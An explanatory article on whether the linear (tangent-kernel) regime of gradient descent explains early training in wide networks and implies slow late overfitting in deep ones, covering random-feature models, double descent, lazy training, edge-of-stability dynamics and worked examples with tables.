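# Does the linear regime of gradient descent explain early training in wide neural networks, and does it imply slow overfitting in deep ones?

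## What are random-feature models, tangent kernels and late overfitting?

A model overfits when its predictions on new data get worse while its fit to the training data keeps improving. In neural networks, this can start late, after a long period of good predictions on new data. Mathematicians can explain the delay in the random-feature model, a simple relative of the neural network, where the patterns that spoil the predictions are the ones the model learns most slowly. Wide neural networks behave much like random-feature models at the start of training, which suggests, but does not prove, that the same explanation applies to them and to the deep networks in everyday use.

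Late overfitting now matters in practice for language models, because the supply of good text grows more slowly than computing power and developers train on the same text repeatedly. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained small language models for many passes over fixed collections of 10 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the web. The loss on held-out text was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the loss on the training text kept falling.

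### Errors, training time and early stopping

Each of the n training examples pairs an input xᵢ, made of d numbers, with a target value yᵢ. The training error of a model f is the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over these examples. The test error is the same average over fresh examples from the same source. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the targets are exact values of a fixed function, with no measurement noise. A model can still overfit in this setting, because fitting a finite set of points leaves its values between them largely unconstrained.

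Gradient descent lowers the training error in small steps. At each step it computes the slope of the error with respect to every parameter and moves the parameters downhill. The learning rate scales the step. Theorists usually prefer gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, in which the parameters move along a smooth path. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) matches the two by setting training time t equal to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and ten thousand at 0.001 both bring training to about t = 10.

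Early stopping means keeping the parameters from some finite time t instead of training to the end. Ali and colleagues trace the practice back to 1989 in neural networks and to 1974 in applied mathematics. They also compare it with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. For linear least squares, they show that the expected squared error of the weights at any time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty 1/t. The classical way to choose the stopping time is to track the error on a separate data set and take the time at which it is lowest, as *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) describes before proposing an alternative. How precise this choice must be depends on how fast the test error rises afterwards; if the rise takes a thousand times longer than the descent, almost any stopping time will do.

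### The random-feature model

A random-feature model has the form

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(x; bⱼ), with j running from 1 to m.

Each φ(x; bⱼ) is a feature, a number computed from the input x and a random vector bⱼ. A common choice is max(0, bⱼ·x), the rectified linear unit or ReLU. The vectors bⱼ stay fixed at their random starting values, and training changes only the output weights aⱼ. *The Generalization Error of Random Features Regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2021) describes the model as a two-layer neural network with a constant first layer, so m is its width. The model is linear in the weights aⱼ, however nonlinear it is in x, so one can solve its training exactly.

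To see how training proceeds, collect the features into a feature matrix Φ with n rows and m columns, whose entry in row i and column j is φ(xᵢ; bⱼ). The model's predictions on the training set are then Φa. Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *The Slow Deterioration of the Generalization Error of the Random Feature Model*, start the weights at zero and run gradient flow on ‖Φa − y‖²/(2n), with an extra factor of 1/m in the speed. Write e = Φa − y for the list of errors on the training examples. It obeys

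de/dt = −G e, where G = ΦΦᵀ/(mn).

G is the n × n Gram matrix. Its entry for two training examples is the inner product of their feature vectors, up to scale. If two examples activate the same features, their entry is large, and correcting the error on one also changes the prediction on the other.

An eigenvector of G is a pattern across the training set, with one number per example. For pictures of zeros and ones, it might be positive on most zeros and negative on most ones. If the pattern has eigenvalue r, the part of the error along it shrinks as exp(−rt), independently of the rest of the error. So r is the pattern's learning rate, though the step size is also called the learning rate. Reducing this part of the error to 1% of its initial size takes about 4.6/r units of time, which is 46 for r = 0.1 and 4.6 million for r = 0.000001.

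The eigenvalue r also measures how strongly the features together vary along the pattern. When r is large, many features rise and fall with the pattern and small weights are enough to reproduce it, but when r is small, the features barely track it, and the model can fit it only with large weights whose effects largely cancel. The weights needed for a pattern of length one have length 1/√(rmn). Small eigenvalues therefore require large weights, which can produce wild predictions between the training points, but they also delay the appearance of those weights. Ma and colleagues base their account of slow deterioration on these two effects.

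### The neural tangent kernel

In an ordinary network training changes all the parameters, and the output is not linear in them. Something close to the Gram matrix still exists. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, considered how a small gradient step on one example changes the output on another. For a network f(x; θ) with one output and parameters θ, the answer depends on

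K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ),

the inner product of the two gradients with respect to the parameters. This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Evaluated at all pairs of training examples and divided by n, it takes the place of G in the equation for the errors. In a random-feature model the gradient with respect to the output weights is simply the list of features, so the NTK matrix is ΦΦᵀ and the Gram matrix of the previous section is a special case.

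Jacot and colleagues computed the leading patterns of the tangent kernel for 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, using a network with hidden layers 10,000 neurons wide. The largest eigenvalue was 0.0457 and belonged to a nearly constant pattern. The next two were 0.00108 and 0.00078, so a network with this kernel learns the overall average about forty times faster than it learns the first real distinction between digits. They took these unequal speeds as a reason to stop training early, since the directions with small eigenvalues are typically noisier.

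Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, a study of image generators, that the equation for the errors is exact, because the NTK on the training data governs gradient flow at any width. But K depends on θ, so it changes during training. Its eigenvalues give the speeds only at one moment, and a direction that is slow now may be fast later. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, the kernel starts at a fixed, computable limit and stays there. In their test at finite width, the kernel of a network 500 neurons wide had visibly grown after 200 steps, while at width 10,000 it had hardly changed.

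A network whose kernel hardly moves trains like a linear model. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, made the comparison explicit with the linearised network, which is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its parameters around their starting values θ₀:

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The linear regime, or lazy training, is the stretch of training during which the real network stays close to this expansion. Feature learning is the opposite case, in which the hidden layers change substantially and the NTK changes with them. If one freezes everything except the last layer, as Lee and colleagues note, the network and its linearisation are identical, and what remains is a random-feature model. (One can also expand around the minimum that training eventually reaches, but that is a different approximation and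 licenses different conclusions.)

### Over-parameterisation and double descent

A model is over-parameterised when it has more free parameters than training examples, and typically many settings of the parameters then fit the data perfectly. The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size that allows a perfect fit. For random features with a single output, it lies at m close to n, where there are about as many adjustable weights as training examples. For ordinary networks, the threshold depends on the total number of parameters. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found it near the number of examples multiplied by the number of outputs, so 4,000 digits in ten classes needed about 40,000 parameters. A two-layer network with one output has roughly m(d + 1) parameters, so its threshold is near m = n/(d +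 1), a much smaller width than the random-feature model needs.

When a linear model can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, gradient descent started from zero converges, as training time goes to infinity, to the fit with the smallest weights, called the minimum-norm solution. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) gives the argument. Every gradient is a combination of the training examples' feature vectors, so the weights stay in the space those vectors span. Only one perfect fit lies in that space. Every other perfect fit adds a component orthogonal to the space, which makes the weights larger without changing any training prediction. Below the threshold, a perfect fit generally doesn't exist, and gradient descent converges to the least-squares solution.

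Even the smallest weights that fit the data can be large. Belkin and colleagues fitted random features to 10,000 MNIST digits and plotted the test error of the final solution against the number of features. The error first fell, then rose to a sharp peak at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak it fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They named this curve double descent. At the threshold there is only one way to fit the data, and it may need very large weights. Extra features allow solutions with smaller weights. In a toy problem with ten data points, going from 40 features to 4,000 cut the (rescaled) size of the weights from about 695 to 159. Mei and Montanari later derived the exact curve for large random-feature models. The peak occurs even when the labels contain no noise, and a well-chosen ridge penalty removes it.

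### From random features to deep networks

In these calculations, double descent describes the model at the end of training, whereas late overfitting is any rise in test error late in training, whatever its cause. Slow deterioration is a kind of late overfitting in which test error stays low for a long time and then rises gradually, because the directions with small eigenvalues are the last to fit.

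E and colleagues suggested that slow deterioration "may also happen for more complicated models, like deep neural networks", but said the conjecture needed further theoretical and numerical study. Ma and colleagues likewise only guessed at a similar effect in two-layer networks. The case for the conjecture draws on two observations in the review by E and colleagues. Wide two-layer networks initially follow the path of a random-feature model, and a linear approximation works near the minimum that a deep network reaches. The argument from early training has four steps.

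1. A random-feature model overfits slowly. This rests on the eigenvalues. There has to be a wide gap between the directions that carry the useful signal and those that do the harm, and a different data set or a different ratio of m to n can narrow it.

2. A wide network follows such a model early in training. How wide is wide enough depends on the sample size, and also on the scale of the starting weights. A network of ordinary width may leave the random-feature path almost at once.

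3. The wide network therefore overfits slowly too. Here the argument passes from early training to late training. Agreement at the start is mostly agreement about directions with large eigenvalues, because little else has moved yet. By the time the small eigenvalues would matter, the kernel may have changed and the old speeds with it.

4. Deep networks do the same. The theory of slow deterioration assumes one trainable layer, squared loss and gradient flow. Practical networks have many layers and often use other losses, with noisy gradients from small batches of data, and any of these could alter the timing.

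Each step of the argument can fail while the others hold. A two-layer network might track its random-feature model closely for the first thousand training steps, then learn better features and never overfit, in which case only the third step of the argument is wrong. The conclusion can also be true if the argument is bad. A deep network may overfit slowly because its kernel keeps changing or its training set is large, not because of small eigenvalues. The rise that Yang and colleagues measured in language models is late overfitting by definition. They also analyse a random-feature model whose test error grows late in training, but the similarity of the two curves does not by itself establish that small eigenvalues determine how fast the language models overfit.

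## Is the network linear near its starting point, or near a minimum?

The word "linear" refers to two different approximations in this subject. Near the initialisation, the network's output is approximately linear in the parameters, and the tangent-kernel argument relies on this. Near a minimum, where training ends, the gradient of the loss is approximately linear in the parameters. The loss itself is approximately quadratic there, because its slope is zero at the minimum and so the linear term of its expansion vanishes. People sometimes confuse the two approximations and wrongly say that the loss is approximately linear near a minimum.

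### Deriving the two approximations

Take the squared loss L = Σ(f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²/(2n), with e again the list of errors, and let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇f(xᵢ; θ). Replacing the network by its linearisation at the start freezes J at its initial value J₀. Gradient flow then gives dθ/dt = −J₀ᵀe/n, and because the errors change by J₀ times the change in θ,

de/dt = −(J₀J₀ᵀ/n) e.

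This is the random-feature equation with K₀/n in place of the Gram matrix, where K₀ = J₀J₀ᵀ is the initial NTK on the training data. The eigenvalues of K₀/n are therefore the learning rates. Lee and colleagues also solved the equation for a new input x. With X for the training inputs and f₀ for the untrained network, the prediction at time t is

f₀(x) + K₀(x, X) K₀⁻¹ (I − exp(−K₀t/n)) (y − f₀(X)).

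Everything in this formula is known before the first training step, so if the linearisation holds, one can compute the whole test-error curve in advance.

Near a minimum θ*, one expands the loss instead of the output:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The gradient is H(θ − θ*), so under gradient flow the displacement along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h shrinks as exp(−ht), and its contribution to the loss shrinks as exp(−2ht).

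The two sets of speeds are related. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use a standard split of the Hessian, which for squared loss reads

H = JᵀJ/n + (1/n) Σ eᵢ ∇²f(xᵢ; θ).

Where the network fits every example, all eᵢ are zero and only the JᵀJ/n term of the Hessian remains. This term has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JJᵀ/n, so the speeds near a perfect fit are eigenvalues of the NTK at the end of training. That kernel is the same as the initial one in a random-feature model, but it can be very different in a network that learns features.

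The expansion at the start therefore describes early training. According to *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Samarin, Roth and Belius, 2020), it covers the whole run only if the network reaches zero loss before its weights leave the region where the expansion is accurate. The expansion at the minimum describes the final approach, taking as given the minimum and any features the network has learned on the way there. Small eigenvalues of H would make the last corrections slow, but whether those corrections hurt predictions on new data depends on the features.

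### A network with two weights

The smallest example has two weights, u and v, and one training example. The output is f = uv, the target is 1 and the loss is (uv − 1)²/2. The gradient of the output is (v, u), so the tangent kernel is a single number, K = u² + v². With e = uv − 1, gradient flow gives

du/dt = −ev, dv/dt = −eu, de/dt = −Ke.

The difference u² − v² keeps its starting value because its rate of change is −2euv + 2euv = 0. Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², and uv = 1 at the end of training, the final kernel u² + v² is √((u₀² − v₀²)² + 4).

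| Start (u, v) | Kernel at start | Kernel at end | Predicted time until the error is 0.01 | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 2 | 230 | 4.6 |
| (10, 0) | 100 | 100.02 | 0.046 | 0.046 |

The weights move from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1). The linearised model keeps a decay rate of 0.02 throughout, while the true rate rises to 2, a hundred times higher. The model's prediction is accurate only while the output has barely changed. At t = 0.1 the output has risen by 0.0022, against a predicted 0.0020. By t = 1 it has risen by 0.059, three times the prediction, and 94% of the initial error remains.

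When training starts from (10, 0) instead, u barely moves, v goes from 0 to about 0.1, and the linearisation stays accurate throughout.

At (1, 1), the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The eigenvalue 2 correctly gives the speed of the final approach to the minimum, and the 0 corresponds to movement along the curve uv = 1, where every point fits equally well. At (0.1, 0.1), the eigenvalues are 0.99 and −0.97. The negative eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which the weights move, so the loss curves downwards along their path and the description near the minimum does not apply.

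### Laziness depends on scale

Any smooth model briefly follows its linearisation at the start of training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use "lazy" only for the less expected case in which the model and its linearisation follow similar paths until training stops. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, writes that if the idea carries over to a large network, the two should match closely in the early epochs (passes over the data), and the match should improve with width and fade as the features change.

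To find out when training is lazy, Chizat and colleagues compare two effects of one small gradient step, the fraction by which the loss falls and the fraction by which the gradient of the output changes. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before that gradient changes noticeably. For squared loss this holds when

κ = ‖f − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

is much smaller than 1 at the start, where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. In the two-weight network, κ is 49.5 at (0.1, 0.1) and 0.01 at (10, 0). (A small κ is sufficient for lazy training, not necessary.)

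The formula does not involve width, and multiplying the output by a large constant α is enough to keep the kernel nearly constant during training. If f = αuv and training starts at (u, v) = (1, 0), the kernel grows from 1 to 2.24 for α = 1, from 100 to 102 for α = 10, and from 10,000 to 10,002 for α = 100. Larger starting weights have the same effect if the initial output stays small. With α = 1 and a start at (10, 10), the initial output is 100, and the kernel falls from 200 to 2 on the way to (1, 1). Chizat and colleagues avoid a large initial output by pairing each neuron with a copy whose output has the opposite sign, so that the untrained network outputs exactly zero.

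Width matters because it affects the same ratio. Suppose the output is the sum of m products uⱼvⱼ divided by √m, with random starting weights of ordinary size. To change the output by 1, the sum has to change by √m, or 1/√m per product. Each weight therefore moves only a little, and the kernel, an average over all the pairs, barely changes. If the sum is divided by m instead, each product has to change by about 1 however large m is, and the network does not become lazy. The theorems on wide networks that make the first case precise depend on the √m scaling as much as on the width.

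Lazy training does not appear to explain why deep networks perform well. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, once normally and once with the output multiplied by ten million to force laziness. Test accuracy for the VGG-11 architecture was 89.7% normally and 61.7% when lazy; for a ResNet it was 91.0% and 56.7%. The lazy networks also fitted only 61% and 55% of their training images. In a related series on a VGG-11 of normal width, the lazy networks showed no overfitting, which surprised the researchers because these models are over-parameterised. They attributed this to poor conditioning, meaning a huge ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. This is some evidence for part of the slow-overfitting claim, since it suggests that a linearised deep network can train too slowly to overfit in practice.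 But the linearised network is a much worse classifier than the networks people use, so we can't assume that those networks also overfit slowly.

### Losses with no finite minimum

The expansion around a minimum needs a minimum at a finite distance. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, the data are separable, and scaling those weights up always lowers the loss further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts regression, which has solutions with finite weights, with separable classification, which has only a limiting direction.

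*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) derives the rates for linear classifiers. The weights grow like log t and the loss falls like 1/t. The direction of the weights approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest margin, but for almost all data sets the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/log t. For example, with a single weight w and loss exp(−w), gradient flow from w = 0 gives w = log(1 + t), so the loss and the curvature both equal 1/(1 + t). Because the curvature falls with the loss instead of staying at a constant h, the loss does not decay exponentially. Reducing it by another factor of 100 takes about 100 times as long as all the training before it.

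This matters for diagnosing late overfitting because small eigenvalues do not cause the slowness. A model with a single feature would show it too. The test loss can rise slowly for the same reason, since the penalty for a misclassified test example grows with the weights. Soudry and colleagues point out that the classifier may still be improving while its loss on held-out data rises.

With cross-entropy loss, the eigenvalues of the Hessian also no longer follow those of the tangent kernel. For two classes, the first term of the Hessian weights each example by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. This weight goes to zero as the model becomes confident. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes from cars and saw the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian fall at the end of training while that of the tangent kernel kept rising.

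Cross-entropy is also a problem for the expansion at the start. Samarin and colleagues chose squared loss for their experiments partly because, under cross-entropy, the loss never reaches zero and the weights must eventually leave the region where the expansion is valid. Lee and colleagues found that if a network and its linearisation have already diverged when this steady growth begins, the gap between them becomes much wider.

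### The edge of stability

Large steps can make gradient descent diverge even where a finite minimum exists. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, a gradient step of size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step carries the weights past the minimum to a point farther away on the other side. Lee and colleagues' theorem on wide networks assumes a step size below essentially this limit.

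Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained real networks on all the data at every step. One network, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, for which the limit is 200. Its sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rose to 200 and then hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the step size so that the limit became 300, the sharpness immediately started to climb again. Small enough steps would keep the sharpness below the limit, but for standard architectures on CIFAR-10 they would have to be unreasonably small. In a VGG network trained by near-exact gradient flow, for example, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

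Under squared loss, a linearised network has a constant Hessian. A run whose sharpness climbs to the edge has therefore already left the linear regime. (The climb is smaller in wider networks, as the theory of lazy training would suggest.)

Why don't the swings blow up? Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, trace the answer to a term that the quadratic approximation drops. Suppose the weights sit a distance x from their average position θ̄, along the sharpest direction q, and let S be the sharpness. Then

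∇L(θ̄ + xq) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xSq + ½x²∇S.

The middle term produces the swings and averages out over them. The last one comes from the third derivatives of the loss. It does not average out, because x² is never negative, and its effect is a small step towards lower sharpness. So when S exceeds 2/η the swings grow, the growing swings push S back down, and then they die away. Averaged over the swings, the weights follow the central flow,

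dθ/dt = −∇L − ½σ²∇S,

where σ² is the variance of the swings and takes exactly the value that keeps S from passing 2/η. In a test on a small vision transformer with η = 0.01, gradient descent stayed near gradient flow until about step 2,900, when the sharpness reached 200. After that it moved steadily away from gradient flow but remained close to the central flow.

In the two-weight network, a step size too large for the starting curvature can greatly change where training ends. At the lazy point (10, 0), the curvature is 100, but gradient descent with η = 0.03 is stable only below about 67. The error therefore grows from −1 to 2 to −4, and reaches about −29 after six steps. Each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²e², where e is the error. This factor is close to 1 while the error is small, but the large errors remove most of the difference between u² and v². Training ends with a kernel of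 about 7.5, while gradient flow from the same point ends with a kernel of 100.02.

The central flow was derived heuristically, and researchers spent much of 2026 making the derivation more rigorous. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, obtains it as the limit of gradient descent in a valley whose walls are very steep compared with the slope of its floor. If ε is the ratio of the floor's slope to that of the walls, the weights swing across the valley and reverse direction at every step, the sharpness corrects itself over roughly 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley takes about 1/ε steps. Berthier presents the result as a conjecture with strong supporting evidence. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the size of the swings its own equation and so reproduces the initial overshoot of the sharpness, which the central flow smooths away. Regis and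 Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive the central flow and a more detailed alternative from a single function of the weights at two successive steps, and extend both to Adam, a widely used optimiser with momentum.

All of these accounts concern training on the full data set at every step. With small random batches, the step size still affects the sharpness, but Cohen, Kaur and colleagues report that the sharpness does not level off at any fixed value. The central flow also does not explain why sharpness rises.

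Training can also combine large steps with a loss that has no minimum. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that on separable data, gradient descent converges to the widest-margin direction at the usual rate of 1/log t, even with steps large enough to reach the edge of stability. Under an exponential loss, steps this large can make training diverge.

The edge of stability can affect slow deterioration, even though it involves the largest eigenvalues and slow deterioration involves the smallest. The two would not interact on an exactly quadratic loss, but in a network the push towards lower sharpness moves the weights and can change the whole kernel, including its small eigenvalues, over the long stretch of training in which overfitting would set in. Training time also stops being comparable across step sizes. Runs with step sizes of 0.01 and 0.001 pass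 through nearly the same states at the same t only until the first of them reaches its edge, and after that they may overfit at different times.

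## Why does the test error of a random-feature model get worse so slowly?

The random-feature model has none of these complications. Its kernel never changes, its squared loss is exactly quadratic, and with a stable step size, gradient descent closely follows gradient flow along the slow directions. So we can write down the model's weights throughout training and see where the overfitting comes from.

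### The weights at time t

Ma and colleagues solve the training dynamics with the singular value decomposition of the feature matrix, Φ = UΣVᵀ. It pairs each pattern uᵢ across the training set with a combination vᵢ of the features. Each pair has a strength λᵢ, called its singular value, and weights equal to vᵢ produce the training predictions λᵢuᵢ. The patterns are orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the combinations.

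Under gradient flow the weights obey da/dt = −Φᵀ(Φa − y)/(mn). Writing a as a sum of terms cᵢvᵢ splits this into a separate equation for each coefficient,

dcᵢ/dt = −λᵢ(λᵢcᵢ − uᵢ·y)/(mn),

and with zero starting weights the solution is

a(t) = Σᵢ (uᵢ·y) · [1 − exp(−λᵢ²t/(mn))]/λᵢ · vᵢ,

where the sum runs over the pairs with λᵢ > 0. The rate in the exponent, λᵢ²/(mn), is the eigenvalue r of the Gram matrix for that pattern.

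By this formula, the weight approaches (uᵢ·y)/λᵢ over a time of order mn/λᵢ², so halving the singular value λᵢ doubles the final weight and quadruples the time needed to approach it. Early in training, the weight is about λᵢt(uᵢ·y)/(mn), so a smaller singular value gives a smaller weight at that stage.

A large weight can spoil the predictions on new inputs when λᵢ is tiny. Averaged over the n training examples, the square of vᵢ·φ(x) is λᵢ²/n, where φ(x) is the list of features of an input x. If λᵢ is tiny, this combination of features is close to zero on the whole training set, so even a huge weight on it changes the training predictions only slightly. But on a new input the combination may not be close to zero, and the huge weight can then change the prediction a lot.

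As an example of how the two effects combine, suppose the targets have a component of root-mean-square size 0.01 in each of three directions, and no feature exceeds 1 in size. Each direction can then shift a prediction on a new input by at most 0.01 × (1 − exp(−rt))/√r.

| Training time t | r = 1 | r = 10⁻⁴ | r = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
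| 10⁶ | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁸ | 0.01 | 1 | 63 |
| No limit | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

The same residual of 0.01 eventually produces a shift of up to 0.01, 1 or 100, depending on the direction, after times of about 1, 10⁴ and 10⁸ respectively. In the slowest direction, the shift can noticeably increase the test error long before it reaches its final size. At t = 10⁶ it is only 1% of that size, but this is already a shift of up to 1.

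### A speed limit on overfitting

The factor (1 − exp(−rt))/√r in this calculation is at most 1/√r. It is also at most t√r, because 1 − exp(−x) is at most x. Both bounds equal √t at r = 1/t. The first is below √t for larger r, and the second is below √t for smaller r, so at time t no direction has a factor above √t, whatever its eigenvalue. The factor is largest for directions with r near 1/t, because faster ones have already settled at modest weights and slower ones have hardly moved.

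Ma and colleagues turn this into a theorem for bounded features and a bounded target function. Let F be the root-mean-square size of the target and S that of a feature. With high probability, and up to small corrections for finite m and n, the model's predictions on new data have a root-mean-square size of at most F·S·√t. The same reasoning applies between two times. If the root-mean-square test error is ε at time t₀, then at any later time t it is at most

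ε + F·S·√(t − t₀).

The theorem assumes nothing about the eigenvalues or the ratio of m to n. (The test error itself is an average of squares, so its long-run growth is at most proportional to t.)

On its own, the bound is too loose to explain a long period of good predictions. For ReLU features with inputs and random vectors on the unit sphere in ten dimensions, S is about 0.22, and the bound reaches the size of the whole target at t = 20. It is loose because it treats every direction as if it contained the entire target. If the slow directions contain only a small part of the target, the actual growth is much slower.

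### Long delays in the experiments

Ma and colleagues fitted ReLU features to real data, 500 MNIST images of zeros and ones. They set the step size to one over the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, so a direction whose eigenvalue is a millionth of the largest takes about a million steps to fit. They then varied the number of features, m. After 10⁴, 10⁵ or 10⁶ steps, the test error mostly fell as m grew, with only a very small bump near m = 500 at 10⁶ steps. The double-descent peak became clear only from 10⁸ steps, so someone who stopped at 10⁶ would have missed it without having to choose the stopping time carefully.

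They also ran a synthetic version, with inputs and random vectors drawn from the unit sphere in ten dimensions and m = n = 500. The test error stayed low from about t = 10 to t = 10⁶ and came close to its high final value only after t = 10⁹. This thousandfold gap between the start and the end of the rise fits the table above, where the slowest direction becomes harmful long before it has finished.

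The amount of overfitting depends strongly on m. At m = 0.9n or 1.1n, the final test error was already much lower than at m = n, and at half or twice n it was only a few times the lowest value reached during training. At m = √n (about 22 features) and m = n² (250,000 features), the researchers saw no appreciable overfitting. Larger final errors also took longer to develop. After the initial descent, almost all the test-error curves stayed below a single curve proportional to √t. The pattern was the same for a cruder feature that equals 1 when bⱼ·x is positive and 0 otherwise.

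Comparing different values of m is more informative than any single curve, because a long delay alone could have many causes. Across values of m, the final error and the length of the delay both change with the smallest eigenvalue, as the formula for a(t) predicts. The comparison is an imperfect test, because changing m also changes which functions the model can represent.

### The three-stage theorem

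To prove that the test error can stay low for a while, Ma and colleagues need assumptions about the target. They consider the kernel that the features define on average as m grows. Its eigenfunctions are patterns over all possible inputs, whereas the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix are patterns over the training set. The theorem takes m = n and assumes that

- the target is exactly the leading eigenfunction of the kernel;
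- the leading eigenvector of the Gram matrix matches this eigenfunction, with an error of order 1/√n;
- the next directions, up to number √n, behave on new inputs almost as they do on the training set.

For these leading directions, the last assumption rules out the danger described above, that a combination of features is tiny on the training set but ordinary in size elsewhere. The paper supports the alignment assumptions with numerical evidence, not a proof.

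Under these conditions, their proof gives a bound on the root-mean-square test error at time t,

exp(−r₁t) + [A + B·d(t)]/n^(1/4),

where r₁ is the largest eigenvalue and A and B are constants. The harmful directions enter through

d(t) = min(√t, t√rₖ, 1/√rₙ),

in which rₖ is the first eigenvalue after the leading √n and rₙ is the smallest of all.

At first the exponential term dominates, and the error falls quickly as the model learns the leading pattern. Once this term is negligible, the error stays low while d(t) is small. Finally d(t) dominates and can grow to 1/√rₙ, which is very large when the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero. The middle stage is long if r₁ is much larger than rₖ. This is plausible for inputs on a sphere, because the kernel's eigenvalues come in groups, with equal values within each group and large gaps between groups.

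The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so it shows that the error cannot rise quickly, but not whether it rises at all. The period it covers is also short unless the data set is very large. If the leading eigenvalues fall at least as fast as 1/k, where k is their rank, the squared error is at most of order 1/√n between t = c log n and t = c n^(1/4), with the same constant c at both ends. But n^(1/4) is smaller than log n for every n from 5 to about 5,500, so for data sets of this size the period is empty. With a million examples, it ends only 2.3 times as late as it starts. In the synthetic experiment, which used 500 examples, the good period ended 100,000 times as late as it started. Guaranteeing a ratio that large would take about 10²⁷ examples.

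So the theorem describes the stages correctly but greatly underestimates how long the middle one lasts. The exact formula for a(t) does better, because inserting the measured singular values gives the whole test-error curve without running gradient descent.

### Why the worst case is m = n

The test error worsens slowly only if some eigenvalues are very small, and random matrix theory predicts when this happens. For a large matrix of independent random entries, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Its lower edge is proportional to (1 − √(m/n))² when the number of features m is below the number of examples n, and to (1 − √(n/m))² when m is above n. This expression equals 0.086 at m = n/2, 0.0026 at m = 0.9n and 0.000025 at m = 0.99n. The slowest direction should therefore take about 3,400 times as long to fit at m = 0.99n as at m = n/2.

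The entries of a feature matrix are not independent, since all the features in a row come from the same input. Ma and colleagues nevertheless found that the formula predicted the smallest eigenvalue well near m = n, in tests with 1,000 examples in ten dimensions. The large eigenvalues stay close to those of the kernel, while the small ones depend mostly on chance. With many more features than examples, the small eigenvalues also approach those of the kernel and move away from zero.

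*On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) studies ordinary least squares, where the smallest positive eigenvalue also controls the excess error of gradient descent. As the number of features increases, this eigenvalue falls and then rises, so the error rises to the double-descent peak and then falls.

### Noise, and why exact labels do not prevent overfitting

Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, had earlier worked out the test error of a linear model over time. In their model, the targets are a random linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance σ². If s² is the variance of the true weights and training starts at zero, each direction contributes an error proportional to

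s² exp(−2rt) + (σ²/r)(1 − exp(−rt))².

The first term is the part of the rule that the model has yet to learn, and it decays. The second is the noise that the model has fitted, and it grows towards σ²/r. Small eigenvalues again add the most error and take the longest to do so. While rt is small, the second term is about σ²rt². For r = 10⁻⁶, it equals σ² at t = 1,000 and approaches a million times σ² once t is several million. So the added error becomes noticeable at a time of order 1/√r and nears its limit at a time of order 1/r.

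When a model has more weights than examples, some directions always have an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Training never changes the weights along these directions, so large random starting weights leave a permanent error. This error is separate from the slow deterioration, and early stopping cannot fix it. With small starting weights, early stopping worked almost as well in this model as the best possible ridge penalty, within 3% in the plotted case.

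How close a linear model is to its interpolation threshold determines both the final error and the delay. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, give formulas for both when the inputs are equally spread in every direction. For noise of variance 1, they yield these values:

| Examples per weight | Final error above the noise | Slowest time scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12 |
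| 1.1 | 10 | 460 |
| 1.01 | 100 | 41,000 |

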